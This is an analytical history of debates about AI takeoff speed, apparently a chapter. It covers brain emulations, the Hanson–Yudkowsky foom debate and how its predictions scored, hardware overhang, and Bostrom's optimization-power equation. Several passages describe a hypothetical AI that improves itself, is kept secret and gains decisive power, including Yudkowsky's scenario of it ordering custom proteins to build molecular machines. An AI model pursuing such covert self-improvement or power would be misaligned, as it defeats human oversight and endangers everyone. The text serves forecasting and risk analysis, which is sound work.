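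Even a long warning might not prevent a dangerous race. In the 2008 debate, the economist James Miller described a group that spends $300 million renting spare computing power, which he estimated would give it the use of $3 billion of hardware for a thousand hours. Its em might think at a tenth of human speed. It would be useless as a worker, but everybody would know that falling hardware costs would make its successors cheap. Miller expected governments to respond by spending trillions of dollars on a race, and feared that the United States and China would each take great risks to win it.

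### Shulman's objection: the first project keeps its ems

Hanson expected the leading firm to sell or rent out its ems because the revenue would be irresistible. Shulman thought it would do better to put them to work on emulation itself. By the time an em engineer costs less to run than a human engineer earns, a project that once depended on a few thousand specialists is limited by hardware instead, because it can run as many em engineers as its computers allow. These ems can master a new field by thinking at high speed and then copy themselves.

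Shulman described the process with three quantities: *s*, the researcher-years the project has spent on improving its ems; *h*, its hardware; and *e*, the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research accumulates at the rate d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*, and *e* rises as *s* grows. If *h* stays constant over time, a project with ten times the hardware goes through the same process ten times as fast. Suppose a project had 3,000 human researchers and can now run 3 million equally good ems. If the work divides perfectly among them, the ems do a year of the human team's research in about nine hours.

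Whether research explodes in the equation depends on how fast *e* grows with *s*. If *e* grows in proportion to *s*, research grows exponentially. If it grows faster than that, research accelerates without limit, and if it grows more slowly, the growth rate falls. Hanson thought the easy savings would soon run out, which corresponds to an *e* that levels off. The project would then do research at a constant, though possibly enormous, rate. Shulman replied that a few thousand people would still have been making good progress when ems became affordable, so a workforce orders of magnitude larger should get much further before it ran out of improvements.

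Yudkowsky doubted the easy savings for a different reason. He didn't see how anyone could make an em thousands of times cheaper without understanding how it worked, and he thought anyone who could do that could also make it smarter. Hanson answered that the first ems would probably simulate far more detail than necessary, so engineers could remove much of it without understanding how the em worked.

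Hanson also accused Shulman of "a basic economic confusion" about the cost of keeping ems in-house. Suppose running an em engineer costs $50,000 a year and she could earn $200,000 working for somebody else. A firm that employs her gives up the $200,000, which is her opportunity cost, so a rival that rents the same engineer for $200,000 is at no disadvantage. Hanson added that if buying from oneself gave a great advantage, firms would all merge into giant cooperatives, but conglomerates usually become more efficient when they break up. Miller pointed out that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed.

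This argument works if somebody is renting out ems. If the leader keeps them all, a rival with unlimited money still can't hire a million experts in brain emulation, because there aren't that many in the world. The opportunity cost of secrecy is the lost revenue, which the leader has to weigh against a growing technical lead. Shulman thought the lead would be worth more, since selling ems would risk exposing the design and would bring in competitors who drove down the price. Rivals could borrow only if lenders trusted the courts to enforce repayment and governments not to seize the technology.

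Shulman expected governments to get involved in any case. A state could seize the leading project, give it a large share of the country's computers, and scan only people whose loyalty it trusted. He also expected copies of one person to cooperate unusually well. Hanson replied that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and that firms would choose people to scan for their sanity and earning power. Shulman answered that a project could test its copies and regularly replace them with earlier saved versions before their values could drift. In a 2010 paper on "superorganisms", he developed the idea that competition could favour groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. If so, copying could make a single organisation larger and more unified than any human firm has been.

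Hanson thought Shulman's fears about war and conquest sounded paranoid, and insisted that ems were not intrinsically more winner-take-all than other technologies that undercut competitors. Both men agreed that cheap copying would bring rapid change, but they disagreed about who would control it. That depends at least as much on secrecy, property law and governments as on brain scanning.

### How far emulation has come

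Since Bostrom wrote, researchers have mapped far larger nervous systems than the roundworm's. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, along with recordings from tens of thousands of its neurons made while the animal was alive. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and fills more than a million cubic millimetres.

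Even a complete map would be only part of an emulation. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an emulation also has to model certain cells other than neurons and the systems that modulate the brain's activity. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a working simulation from a fly's wiring diagram, and it correctly predicted the activity of some neurons involved in tasting and feeding. But it treated every neuron as the same simple device, differing only in its connections and the type of signal it sends, and it could not learn. The simulation was a useful model of some circuits but fell well short of a copy of a particular fly.

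Computing has advanced much further, mainly because the AI industry has paid for it. In 1994, Hanson supposed, purely for illustration, that an em would need 10¹⁵ instructions per second and 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory. A single mid-2020s AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ simple arithmetic operations per second, although it has well under a hundredth of that memory. If emulation requires simulating the brain in much more detail, computers may still be far too weak. But if Hanson's assumption is anywhere near right, scanning and cell models are now the bottlenecks. Sandberg associated both of these bottlenecks with many ems arriving at once.

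Few people now expect emulation to bring about the transition to advanced AI. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines whether emulation could still arrive in time to make that transition safer, and concludes that spending $100 million on it beforehand is probably not cost-effective. Most of the value would come from a scenario in which a worldwide moratorium on AI gave emulation time to mature and ems then greatly reduced the risk. The memo rates both developments as unlikely.

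### Testing the economics without ems

Hanson expected brain emulation to come first mainly because other AI research seemed to be progressing slowly, and that reason has held up badly. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he said he had asked researchers with at least twenty years in AI how far their field had come in the last twenty. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, reaching human level would take two to four centuries, leaving plenty of time to develop brain scanning. Neural networks have since improved far faster. His estimate was probably wrong because he extrapolated a rate reported by specialists, many of whom worked on methods that scaling later overtook.

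His forecast of an economy of ems remains untested because it depends on brain emulation, which has not been achieved. His predictions about the selection of people willing to work for very little also remain untested, as does the disputed question of whether copies of one person would stay loyal to each other. Both depend on human motives that AI systems need not share.

The economics of copying carries over more easily to neural networks, because the owner of a trained network can also copy it in seconds to do more work. Hanson had begun to separate the two questions himself in *Detailed Description of "AI as Software Broad Analysis"* (2015), a grant proposal. It distinguished emulation from AI that comes from steadily accumulating software or from a sudden breakthrough, and proposed to study the software route in a world where no single system dominates.

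His prediction about wages becomes a prediction about the price of AI work. If several companies offer AI workers of similar quality, that price should fall towards the cost of running the hardware, though companies may charge more for a time to recover training costs. If one company has a much better system, it can keep its price well above the running cost. A shrinking gap between price and running cost would be evidence for his view. Falling prices alone would not confirm it, because hardware and software also get cheaper.

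The growth argument is harder to transfer from ems to other AI systems. An em can do nearly everything its original did, so factories that make ems produce complete substitutes for people. AI systems may do some jobs very well and others hardly at all. Suppose people remain necessary for tasks that account for a tenth of output, in a formula like the one above. Doubling all the machines and AI workers then multiplies output by 1.87 instead of 2. After ten such doublings, output has grown 512-fold and the machinery 1,024-fold, so reinvesting the same share of output makes the economy grow only half as fast. If the tasks that need people account for half of output, ten doublings raise it just 32-fold, and growth slows to 1/32 of its original rate. Rapid growth could therefore begin before AI can do everything, but it would not last as it would with ems. If no amount of machinery can even partly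 replace people in these tasks, growth would slow much sooner.

AI companies also face the choice Hanson and Shulman argued about, whether to rent out their best systems or reserve them for their own research. Hanson's expectation would be right if the leaders rented out their best systems promptly and rivals stayed within about a year of them. Shulman's would be right if a leader kept its best system to itself, used it to build the next one, and drew further ahead each time.

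## 2008–2013: the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and how its predictions scored

Hanson's argument with Shulman about ems was a side issue in a longer dispute with Yudkowsky about AI that people design from scratch. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog through November and December 2008 and debated in person in 2011. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote a technical report on the subject, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Hanson and Yudkowsky's 700-page book contains the blog exchange, the debate and the report. In 2023 the LessWrong writer 1a3orn went through the book to find out whose predictions had turned out better, and published the results as *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*.

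Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean a fast, local increase in one AI's ability. The increase would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and it would make that one system far smarter than anything else around. In his view, the system could soon produce technology that would take people decades, probably including molecular machines, which it might start to build by ordering custom proteins over the Internet.

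Before the 2008 exchange ended, Yudkowsky relaxed his time limit, writing that his argument would still hold if foom took two years, a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's sense. Hanson replied that if other people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping such a project secret for two years would be difficult but not unheard of. Hanson also expected much faster growth, but thought the transition to it would take several years. He thought their real disagreement was about locality.

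### How one improvement might lead to many

Yudkowsky gave several reasons why steady effort might produce a sudden rise in ability. One was a cascade, in which each development makes another possible. For example, farming led to settled trade, trade to records of debt, and records to writing. He guessed that human ancestors had gone through a similar cascade of mental changes without any increase in selection pressure, and that this cascade never started in chimpanzees.

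A cycle is more regular, because its output becomes its next input. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that split, on average, *k* further atoms. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006 and its output doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky suggested thinking of a self-improving AI similarly, with *k* as the average number of further improvements each improvement makes possible. He admitted that the AI would behave less smoothly, since it has to invent something new each time.

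Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. He expected a jump when an AI came to understand AI theory as well as human researchers do. Recursion is the loop he had described for seed AI in 2002. For example, an AI that finds a better way to store memories can install it in itself and use its better memory on the next problem.

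Yudkowsky's own examples show that recursion alone achieves little. An optimising compiler can process its own code, but its gains may shrink like those in Chalmers's example. If the first pass makes it 20% faster and each later gain is a fifth of the one before, it will never be more than 25% faster. Eurisko, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, could revise its own rules of thumb, including those for revising rules. It became champion at a war game without having played a human before, but it soon ran out of useful changes.

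Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving system should either stall or explode. Progress at a rate in between would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole". His evidence was that natural selection, at roughly constant strength, had improved brains at a steady or rising rate. Brains of constant design had then improved technology exponentially or faster. He saw no reason for progress to stay at a pace people would find comfortable if the technology could redesign the brain.

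Yudkowsky's own figures for nuclear reactions show a gap in this argument. In a plutonium accident, he noted, the same *k* of 1.0006 could double the output in a tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster than in Fermi's reactor. So *k* determines whether output grows, but the speed also depends on the time per cycle, as it did with Good's redesigns. Suppose each round of improvement makes an AI 20% more capable but requires a three-month training run. Its ability then roughly doubles every year, which is neither a stall nor an explosion within weeks. The keyhole is narrow only if a smarter AI can also shorten its rounds, which is hard if they depend on scarce hardware.

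Yudkowsky expected the returns on better algorithms to dominate, and he didn't expect hardware to be the constraint. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, as 1a3orn quotes it, he ranked having better-designed minds first, larger or faster minds second, and more minds third. An AI can start using a better algorithm immediately, but somebody has to buy or build a larger computer.

Yudkowsky stated this view most boldly in a comment in December 2008. He wrote that Moravec had predicted well how much computing power people would have by then, but had probably overestimated how much a human-level mind requires. Yudkowsky suspected that such a mind could run on an ordinary desktop computer of 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. He thought that because neurons are so slow, the brain must use its enormous number of them wastefully. He called the desktop figure "just a very rough eyeball estimate",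 with no real numbers behind it.

### Many small innovations

Hanson imagined a company that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and keep everything secret until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He thought the closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but he had lost most of his funding by the early 1970s.

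Hanson thought Engelbart had lacked more than a few key ideas. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that the mouse had a *k* well below 1, because it helped with only a small part of the work and could not design a better mouse. Engelbart's failure is therefore weak evidence about a program that can do the whole job, but it shows that being early with a powerful tool is not enough.

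Hanson also questioned whether an AI could grow as much as a foom requires. He estimated that for one AI to rise from insignificance to more power than the rest of the world, its abilities would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. To do that in a week, they would have to double about every two and a half hours. Twenty deep insights that each doubled its effectiveness would multiply its ability by only a million. Yudkowsky replied that he did not expect all this growth in a week. He expected people to spend years bringing the AI to a critical point, after which growth of two to six orders of magnitude would be enough for it to develop nanotechnology.

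Hanson also saw nothing exceptional in a feedback loop. He argued that dozens of factors in a real economy speed each other up, yet growth usually stays exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. He accused Yudkowsky of picking two factors and leaving out the rest, including diminishing returns. In a 2010 post he compared a mind to a city. Cities work well, he argued, because of countless details that depend on each other, so nobody expects a theorist to discover the principle of cities and build one vastly better than all others.

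Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, meaning the many small parts that developers can add or replace. If AIs improved mainly by accumulating content, and developers followed common standards, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead. Yudkowsky thought sharing content would be hard. In 2008 almost nobody installed another program's learned knowledge in a new AI system. He argued that even two AIs with identical code might each form a concept of an apple that the other could not read. He thought an AI's improvements to its own code would be even harder to transfer to a rival with a different design. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start with many designs and then converge on a few.

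Yudkowsky forecast a sudden, fast and local rise, and each part of the forecast depended on a different assumption. The rise would be sudden if a few deep insights separated weak AI from strong AI, fast if those insights ran on hardware the project already had, and local if rivals could not copy them. Some of these assumptions could hold without the others. A few insights that anyone could copy might produce a fast takeoff across the whole industry. Private improvements that each required a new data centre might let one project pull ahead over several years.

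### Who would have been more surprised?

1a3orn considered only predictions on which strong evidence had arrived since the debate began. Few of them came with probabilities, so 1a3orn could not calculate a Brier score. Instead, 1a3orn asked whether someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by the following fifteen years.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's call |
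|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| What matters more to progress? | Algorithms | Hardware and accumulated content | Hanson |
| Can AIs share what they learn? | With great difficulty | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements spread between projects? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
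| How much does existing human knowledge matter? | Little, given the right architecture | A great deal | Undecided |
| How many insights are still missing? | Perhaps ten, or only one or two | Very many, mostly small | Depends on the reading |

Lenat started Cyc after Eurisko because he concluded that AIs learn slowly when they know little. His team entered facts by hand, and the database now holds about 25 million statements. Hanson hoped that such a system would eventually know enough to read and learn for itself. Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English word in Cyc with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. He expected it to do a little arithmetic and logic but show no knowledge of the real world. Language models have since far surpassed Cyc without using its database.

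1a3orn thought Yudkowsky had missed perhaps the central trend of the period, the growth in compute. Modern deep learning is usually dated to 2012, when AlexNet, an image-recognition network, won attention largely because training on graphics chips let its creators make it much bigger. Training compute then doubled about every six months until 2020, a 65,000-fold increase in eight years. Hanson had written in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously".

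This miss is more striking because one of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts described an approach close to the one companies have since taken. The post lists ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. The first is to work out how many operations the brain performs, raise enough venture capital for a computer that can match it, and run the best available neural networks on it. Yudkowsky allowed that people who believed this would work were not necessarily wrong, but he saw the belief as an excuse for avoiding the real problem.

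Hanson made a comparable mistake in the post where he predicted convergence, calling it "pure fantasy" that human-level intelligence could come from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Developers build language models in much this way, by training a general-purpose network on enormous amounts of text. One commenter on 1a3orn's post objected that Hanson's admiration for Cyc implied that deep learning couldn't work, because he expected each skill to need its own engineering. Hanson was right that AI would need a vast stock of human knowledge, but he expected people to encode much of it by hand. Systems instead learned it for themselves, as Yudkowsky had predicted, though he thought a well-designed mind would need less data than a person does.

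1a3orn left the question of human knowledge open because the evidence is mixed. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games, and Yudkowsky claimed it as support. Hanson called it very slight evidence, since he had always expected narrow tools to progress quickly without such knowledge. DeepMind's later program for the more complicated game StarCraft II did start from human games, and GPT-4's training data included a large share of everything people have written. If systems like GPT-4 are the better guide to general intelligence, the evidence slightly favors Hanson.

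Yudkowsky later said he had predicted in the debate that simple architectures would generalise across many domains, but 1a3orn could not find a clear statement of this. Overall, 1a3orn judged that Hanson had done a little better, and thought a reader who weighted the questions differently could call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. A later reviewer was less impressed with either man, and suggested that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting if people still argue about how it turned out after its time has passed.

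### Objections to the scores

Several commenters thought Yudkowsky deserved more credit for emphasizing insight. The transformer, the network design behind most modern language models, is a fairly simple idea, and to one of them GPT-4 seemed to be mainly a much larger GPT-3 with a lot of engineering. 1a3orn had cited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who attributed the improvement to many small changes. Another commenter imagined sending either modern chips or modern research papers back to 2008, and thought the papers would speed up progress more. The transformer suggests that Yudkowsky's and Hanson's mechanisms can operate together. It was the kind of powerful single insight Yudkowsky expected, but it gave nobody a lasting monopoly because Google's researchers published it and everyone else could use it.

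One commenter defended the desktop estimate by distinguishing between running a model and training it. By 2023 people could run a respectable language model on a laptop, although training one took huge amounts of compute. Thinking may therefore need little compute, and only finding the right program may need a lot. Another replied that models small enough for a laptop were much worse than the best ones and did not keep learning, which is a large part of intelligence. Even if the defence is right, it does not support the forecast of weeks or hours. A foom consists of many successive improvements, so if each one needs a large training run, training limits the pace, however little compute the finished system needs.

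The judgments about sharing were the most strongly disputed. As evidence that neural networks can exchange what they have learned, 1a3orn pointed out that developers adapt language models to handle images, and that two image generators can be merged by averaging their internal numbers. Critics answered that companies mostly train each new model from scratch and discard what the old one learned, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Others cited experiments in which averaging also worked for language models, but it generally requires networks that shared the early part of their training. Hobbyists had also trained small models on text written by GPT-4. This transfers some knowledge, but the small model learns it from the text rather than by copying GPT-4's internal numbers.

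Hanson therefore seems to have been right about methods, but the case is much weaker for learned content. Methods matter more to a local takeoff, because a rival that can use the same design and buy similar data doesn't need the leader's trained weights. But the evidence comes from improvements that people found and chose to publish. Yudkowsky was writing about changes an AI makes to itself, which a company could keep secret even if they would work in a competitor's system.

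Another objection was that it was too early to score most of the debate, since it is mainly about what happens once AI can do AI research. In his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky said what would count against him. He allowed that programmers with only partial insight might push a system smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this less likely than the alternatives and would count it as a partial miss. He ruled out that programmers would then take the same system past the smartest people to a mildly superhuman level and its intelligence would keep rising smoothly, with no explosion.

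## 2010: the argument that spare hardware makes a late arrival sudden

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI mainly needed cheaper computers or better ideas. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, a paper for a philosophy conference in Munich, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) argued that the answer also affects how suddenly AI will arrive. If cheap enough computers come last, the first human-level AI should be expensive and its successors should multiply gradually. But if the ideas come last, computers will already be cheap, and the first working program could run in a great many copies at once. Either could happen on any route that ends in software.

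### The argument, step by step

Shulman and Sandberg began with a popular argument about when human-level AI will arrive, which they attributed to Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge, among others. The argument is that computers more powerful than the brain will be cheap within a few decades, that the software will probably follow within two decades after that, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Bostrom (1998) had made a similar argument in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, and expected superhuman AI in the first third of this century.

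In a blog post about the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg wrote that critics usually attack the step from hardware to software, as Chalmers did. Vinge had seen this difficulty too. He expected developing the software to involve many false starts, so machines would become self-aware only after hardware had become more powerful than the brain.

Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the software came quickly, and what would follow if it did not:

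1. An AI can do more with more hardware. It may think faster, think better or work in more copies.
2. Hardware keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone can write the software.
3. Suppose the software is ready while hardware is still expensive. Somebody will build the first AI as soon as they can barely afford it, so it will use nearly all the computing power its makers can get. Further growth has to wait for more hardware, and at first it goes no faster than Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips.
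4. Suppose instead that hardware has been cheap for years when somebody finally writes the software. The makers can immediately run many copies, or a much faster or larger version.
5. An early arrival should therefore be gentler than a late one.

Sandberg added that it seemed hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth.

The fourth step describes a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software does. If the software comes first, the earliest systems are expensive and stay rare. "Early" and "late" here are relative to the price of hardware, so a date such as 2035 could be either.

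People also use the term in other ways. The post *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that when its author asked some friends what the term meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post calls this definition useless, because with good enough methods very little hardware might be enough. Some recent writers apply the term to neural networks, because training one takes far more hardware than running a copy.

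### A billion-dollar computer

Suppose a human-level AI needs a computer that costs $1 billion today, the price of computing halves every two years, and the project has $1 billion to spend on hardware.

| When the software arrives | Hardware cost of one copy | Copies the project can run at once |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $1 billion | 1 |
| In 10 years | $31 million | 32 |
| In 20 years | About $1 million | 1,024 |
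| In 30 years | About $31,000 | About 33,000 |

If the software arrives now, the same budget will still buy 1,024 copies in twenty years, but people will have spent those years living with one copy, then two, then four. If the software arrives in twenty years, the number goes from zero to 1,024 in one step. A late arrival is more sudden, but it does not bring superintelligence sooner. The world with the early arrival would probably be further ahead by then, because its AIs would have been working all along.

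The size of the jump depends on the price trend. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* supposed that an AI might cost a million dollars in 2020, a thousand in 2030 and one dollar in 2040. That price halves about every year, so a twenty-year delay would multiply the number of copies a given budget could buy by about a million. If the price halved only every four years, the multiple would be 32. Specialists disagreed about the trend. Moravec wrote in 2009 that cost reductions had slowed since 1990, but Grace (2015) knew of no evidence for this.

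The example also holds the budget fixed. A government that reacted to the first AI by spending $1 trillion could immediately pay for a thousand copies, as many as the original budget would buy after twenty years of falling prices. But it could only run them if the computers already existed and their owners would sell or rent them. Otherwise it would have to wait for factories to make the chips. An overhang therefore depends on both the price of hardware and how much of it people could quickly switch to AI.

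### Miller's slow and expensive first system

The gentle case depends on somebody paying for an AI when it is barely affordable. Moravec had doubted this in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He estimated that the best experimental supercomputers of the time were close to the brain's power, but he saw no reason to tie up a $20 million machine to develop one artificial human when millions of real humans were available. He thought AI research would have to wait for cheaper computers. If so, the first AI might run on an ordinary machine, and plenty of other machines would be available to run copies.

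Miller gave a reason to expect the opposite in "Billion Dollar Bots", his 2008 contribution to Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate. He argued that the first to emulate a brain would gain such prestige that many firms and rich people would do it even at a large loss. He also pointed out that better software and more hardware can substitute for each other, so the first success could come from poor software on an enormous computer. In his scenario, the first emulation therefore needs $3 billion worth of rented hardware to think at a tenth of human speed. Vinge had mentioned a similarly slow machine, but thought it far-fetched.

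Miller expected the first em to give years of warning, and we can roughly estimate how many from his figures. If speed rises in proportion to hardware, an em that thinks at human speed needs $30 billion of hardware. That cost must fall 30,000-fold to reach Sandberg's threshold of $1 million, where ems begin to compete with people. This takes about thirty years if the price of computing halves every two years. Hanson expected that engineers could easily make the software roughly a thousand times more efficient. If they did so soon after the first success, the remaining thirtyfold fall would take about ten years.

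In Miller's scenario, emulation arrives gradually because hardware is the last obstacle. Sandberg's 2010 post, like his later model, allowed for a hardware overhang if neuroscience was the last obstacle instead. Somebody might also write a self-improving program when computers were barely powerful enough to run it, and the program would then need better ones. The older expectation that programs would arrive suddenly and emulation gradually therefore depends on an extra assumption, that the last obstacle is insight for programs and hardware for emulation.

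Sandberg thought a late, sudden arrival would be dangerous because it would leave little time to make AIs safe and would tempt the leading project to cut corners. He considered speeding up brain scanning, in the hope that emulation would come while hardware was still scarce. He also considered deliberately slowing Moore's law, though he doubted that anyone would want to.

### Whether hardware and software advance separately

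A long overhang can build up only if cheap hardware does little to help people find the software. In their talk, Shulman and Sandberg found a weak link between hardware and software progress in many areas. Better hardware had improved chess programs, text processing and computer vision, and the growth of computing had drawn more clever people into the field. But better software had often produced larger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without any comparable improvement in machine intelligence. In their 2012 case for an intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser and Salamon also declined to assume that hardware trends determine software progress.

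Sandberg inferred that AI probably still needed rare insights. The evidence for this was weaker than it looked, because extra hardware may help little until there is enough for a particular method, and then help a great deal, as it did with AlexNet two years after the talk.

If software and hardware can replace each other, as Miller remarked, then human-level AI requires no fixed amount of hardware. This raises a further difficulty for the argument. Suppose that human-level AI would take a $1 trillion computer with today's methods, and that better software and cheaper chips each halve the cost every two years. Together they halve it every year, so it falls to about $1 billion in ten years. A project with that budget can then run one copy with no hardware to spare, so no overhang has built up even though the software was missing for ten years.

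If somebody finds a method a thousand times more efficient after nine years, when the cost is about $2 billion, the cost drops to $2 million and the same project can run about 500 copies. In this model, an overhang comes from a sudden advance in software, however long the software took. An arrival can therefore be both late and smooth if software improves in small steps. Hanson and Yudkowsky had already failed to settle whether it would.

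Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, considered the related worry that hardware would keep improving during a pause in AI development and cause a jump when the pause ended. He looked for similar cases in other technologies and found none. This counts somewhat against the spare-hardware argument, but few other technologies can be copied as cheaply as software.

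Inputs other than hardware and software may also be scarce. Sandberg himself listed seven possible limits on how fast intelligence could amplify itself, including investment, economic growth and the time needed to gather experimental evidence. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article from the think tank IEET, reproduces his list and argues that these limits don't rule out an explosion. Even if that is correct, the limits could slow an explosion down. For example, if AI arrives late because experiments are slow, its first copies will also have to wait for experiments.

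### Whether copies add up

Salamon (2011) gave copying and high running speed as two of four reasons to expect rapid progress after the first human-level AIs. Shulman's equation for ems implies that 1,024 times the hardware would compress ten years of research into less than four days. That would be a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense if the research led to superintelligence. But the speedup requires the work to divide perfectly among the copies.

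Sandberg's explanation for the slow progress of AI software makes that doubtful. He thought that 10,000 researchers working for one year probably could not beat 1,000 working for ten, because some insights and experiments depend on earlier ones. If this is why the software comes late, it should also limit what a thousand AI researchers can do. If a tenth of the work must happen in sequence and nobody can speed it up, ten years of research would still take 1,024 copies just over a year, which would be a moderate takeoff.

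Faster thinking would help more than extra copies, because it speeds up reasoning that has to happen in sequence. But cheaper hardware does not necessarily make a single mind faster. Since the mid-2000s, individual processor cores have sped up much less than before, and chip makers have put more cores on each chip. A mind can use many processors at once only if they can exchange results quickly enough, so Sandberg's list includes bandwidth and speed-of-light delay.

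Extra hardware may also add less intelligence than the argument assumes. In chess, each doubling of computing power has tended to add a roughly constant number of rating points, so exponential growth in hardware has produced only steady gains in performance. Thorstad argues more generally in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that forecasts of an intelligence explosion rely on growth assumptions with too little support. Diminishing returns to hardware matter less for ordinary work, where a thousand copies of an AI can do a thousand separate jobs without being any cleverer than one. Spare hardware is therefore a better reason to expect a sudden increase in the amount of work AIs do than a sudden rise to superintelligence.

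### If the first version is wasteful

An early arrival might be less gradual than Shulman and Sandberg expected. If the first AI uses all of a billion-dollar computer, and its makers then find a way to run it on a thousandth of the hardware, they can run a thousand copies on the same computer. A comment on the *Taboo* post calls this room for improvement a "post-AGI" overhang. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level AI.

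LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* suggests that the first version may use hardware inefficiently if its makers imitate the brain, because the brain's methods did not evolve to run on computers and are unlikely to be the most efficient ones for AI. The entry also cites a report by the US president's science advisers, which found that computers solved a standard production-planning problem about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000.

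Software savings can evidently be large enough to matter, at least for a well-defined mathematical problem. But these savings took fifteen years. The algorithms doubled in efficiency about once a year, so a thousandfold saving took about ten years. At that rate, an early takeoff would outpace Moore's law but still last years. It would be much faster only if the AIs could find the savings much sooner than people did.

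A late arrival could also start with an inefficient program. Programmers with plenty of hardware have little reason to write efficient code, and their first success might need all the hardware they have. They could then run only one copy at first, as an early project would, and the speed of takeoff would depend on how quickly they or their AI could reduce the computing power the program needs.

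## 2014: Bostrom's equation and his comparison of the routes

Shulman and Sandberg's argument was about one input, spare hardware. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the routes more generally, by asking how hard it would be to raise intelligence on each and how much effort would go into doing so. He admitted that history was against a fast or moderate takeoff. The Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, and he knew of nothing comparable that had happened in months or hours, outside "myth and religion". He still thought that a takeoff would probably be explosive if it happened at all. He reasoned from this equation:

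Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given gain in intelligence requires. Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 6*, her notes for an online reading group on the book, that the equation is true by definition. It can't be used to predict anything without assumptions about how effort and recalcitrance change as the system gets more intelligent.

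### Three growth curves

If outside researchers supply constant effort and recalcitrance stays the same, the system's intelligence *I* grows linearly: d*I*/d*t* = *c*, where *c* is a constant.

If the system does the design work itself, and a system twice as intelligent does twice as much of it, then d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, and intelligence grows exponentially.

If recalcitrance also halves whenever intelligence doubles, each doubling makes progress four times as fast. Then d*I*/d*t* = *kI*², and intelligence reaches infinity on a definite date, as it does in Solomonoff's equations.

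Bostrom's own illustration combines outside effort with the system's. Thorstad reports that intelligence in it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. These figures fit a model in which outside researchers alone, with constant effort, would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, which means that recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/*I*. When the system starts to contribute as well, its effort equals the outsiders' at first and then grows in proportion to its intelligence. If *I* starts at 1 and *t* is in months, the solution is *I* = 2^(*t*/18) ÷ (2 − 2^(*t*/18)), and the denominator reaches zero at 18 months.

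| Effort and recalcitrance | Growth | Twofold | Tenfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both constant | Linear | 18 months | 13.5 years | About 1,500 years |
| Effort proportional to intelligence, recalcitrance constant | Exponential | 18 months | 5 years | 15 years |
| Outside effort plus the system's own, recalcitrance falling as 1/*I* | Faster than exponential | 7.5 months | 15.5 months | Just under 18 months |

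The first two rows assume that the first doubling takes 18 months. Exponential growth at that rate is not obviously an explosion. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy notes in a blog post that computing power has grown this fast for decades, about ten-billion-fold in all, without fundamentally changing human existence.

Bostrom did not take the equation's infinite result literally. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a defence of the book by the institute Yudkowsky founded, quotes his remark that the equations are "intended for illustration only". He expected recalcitrance to stop behaving this way near the physical limits of computing, if not sooner. Thorstad argues that rapid growth often stops earlier than that, and cites a 1960 model of world population that fitted the past well but predicted an infinite population by 2026.

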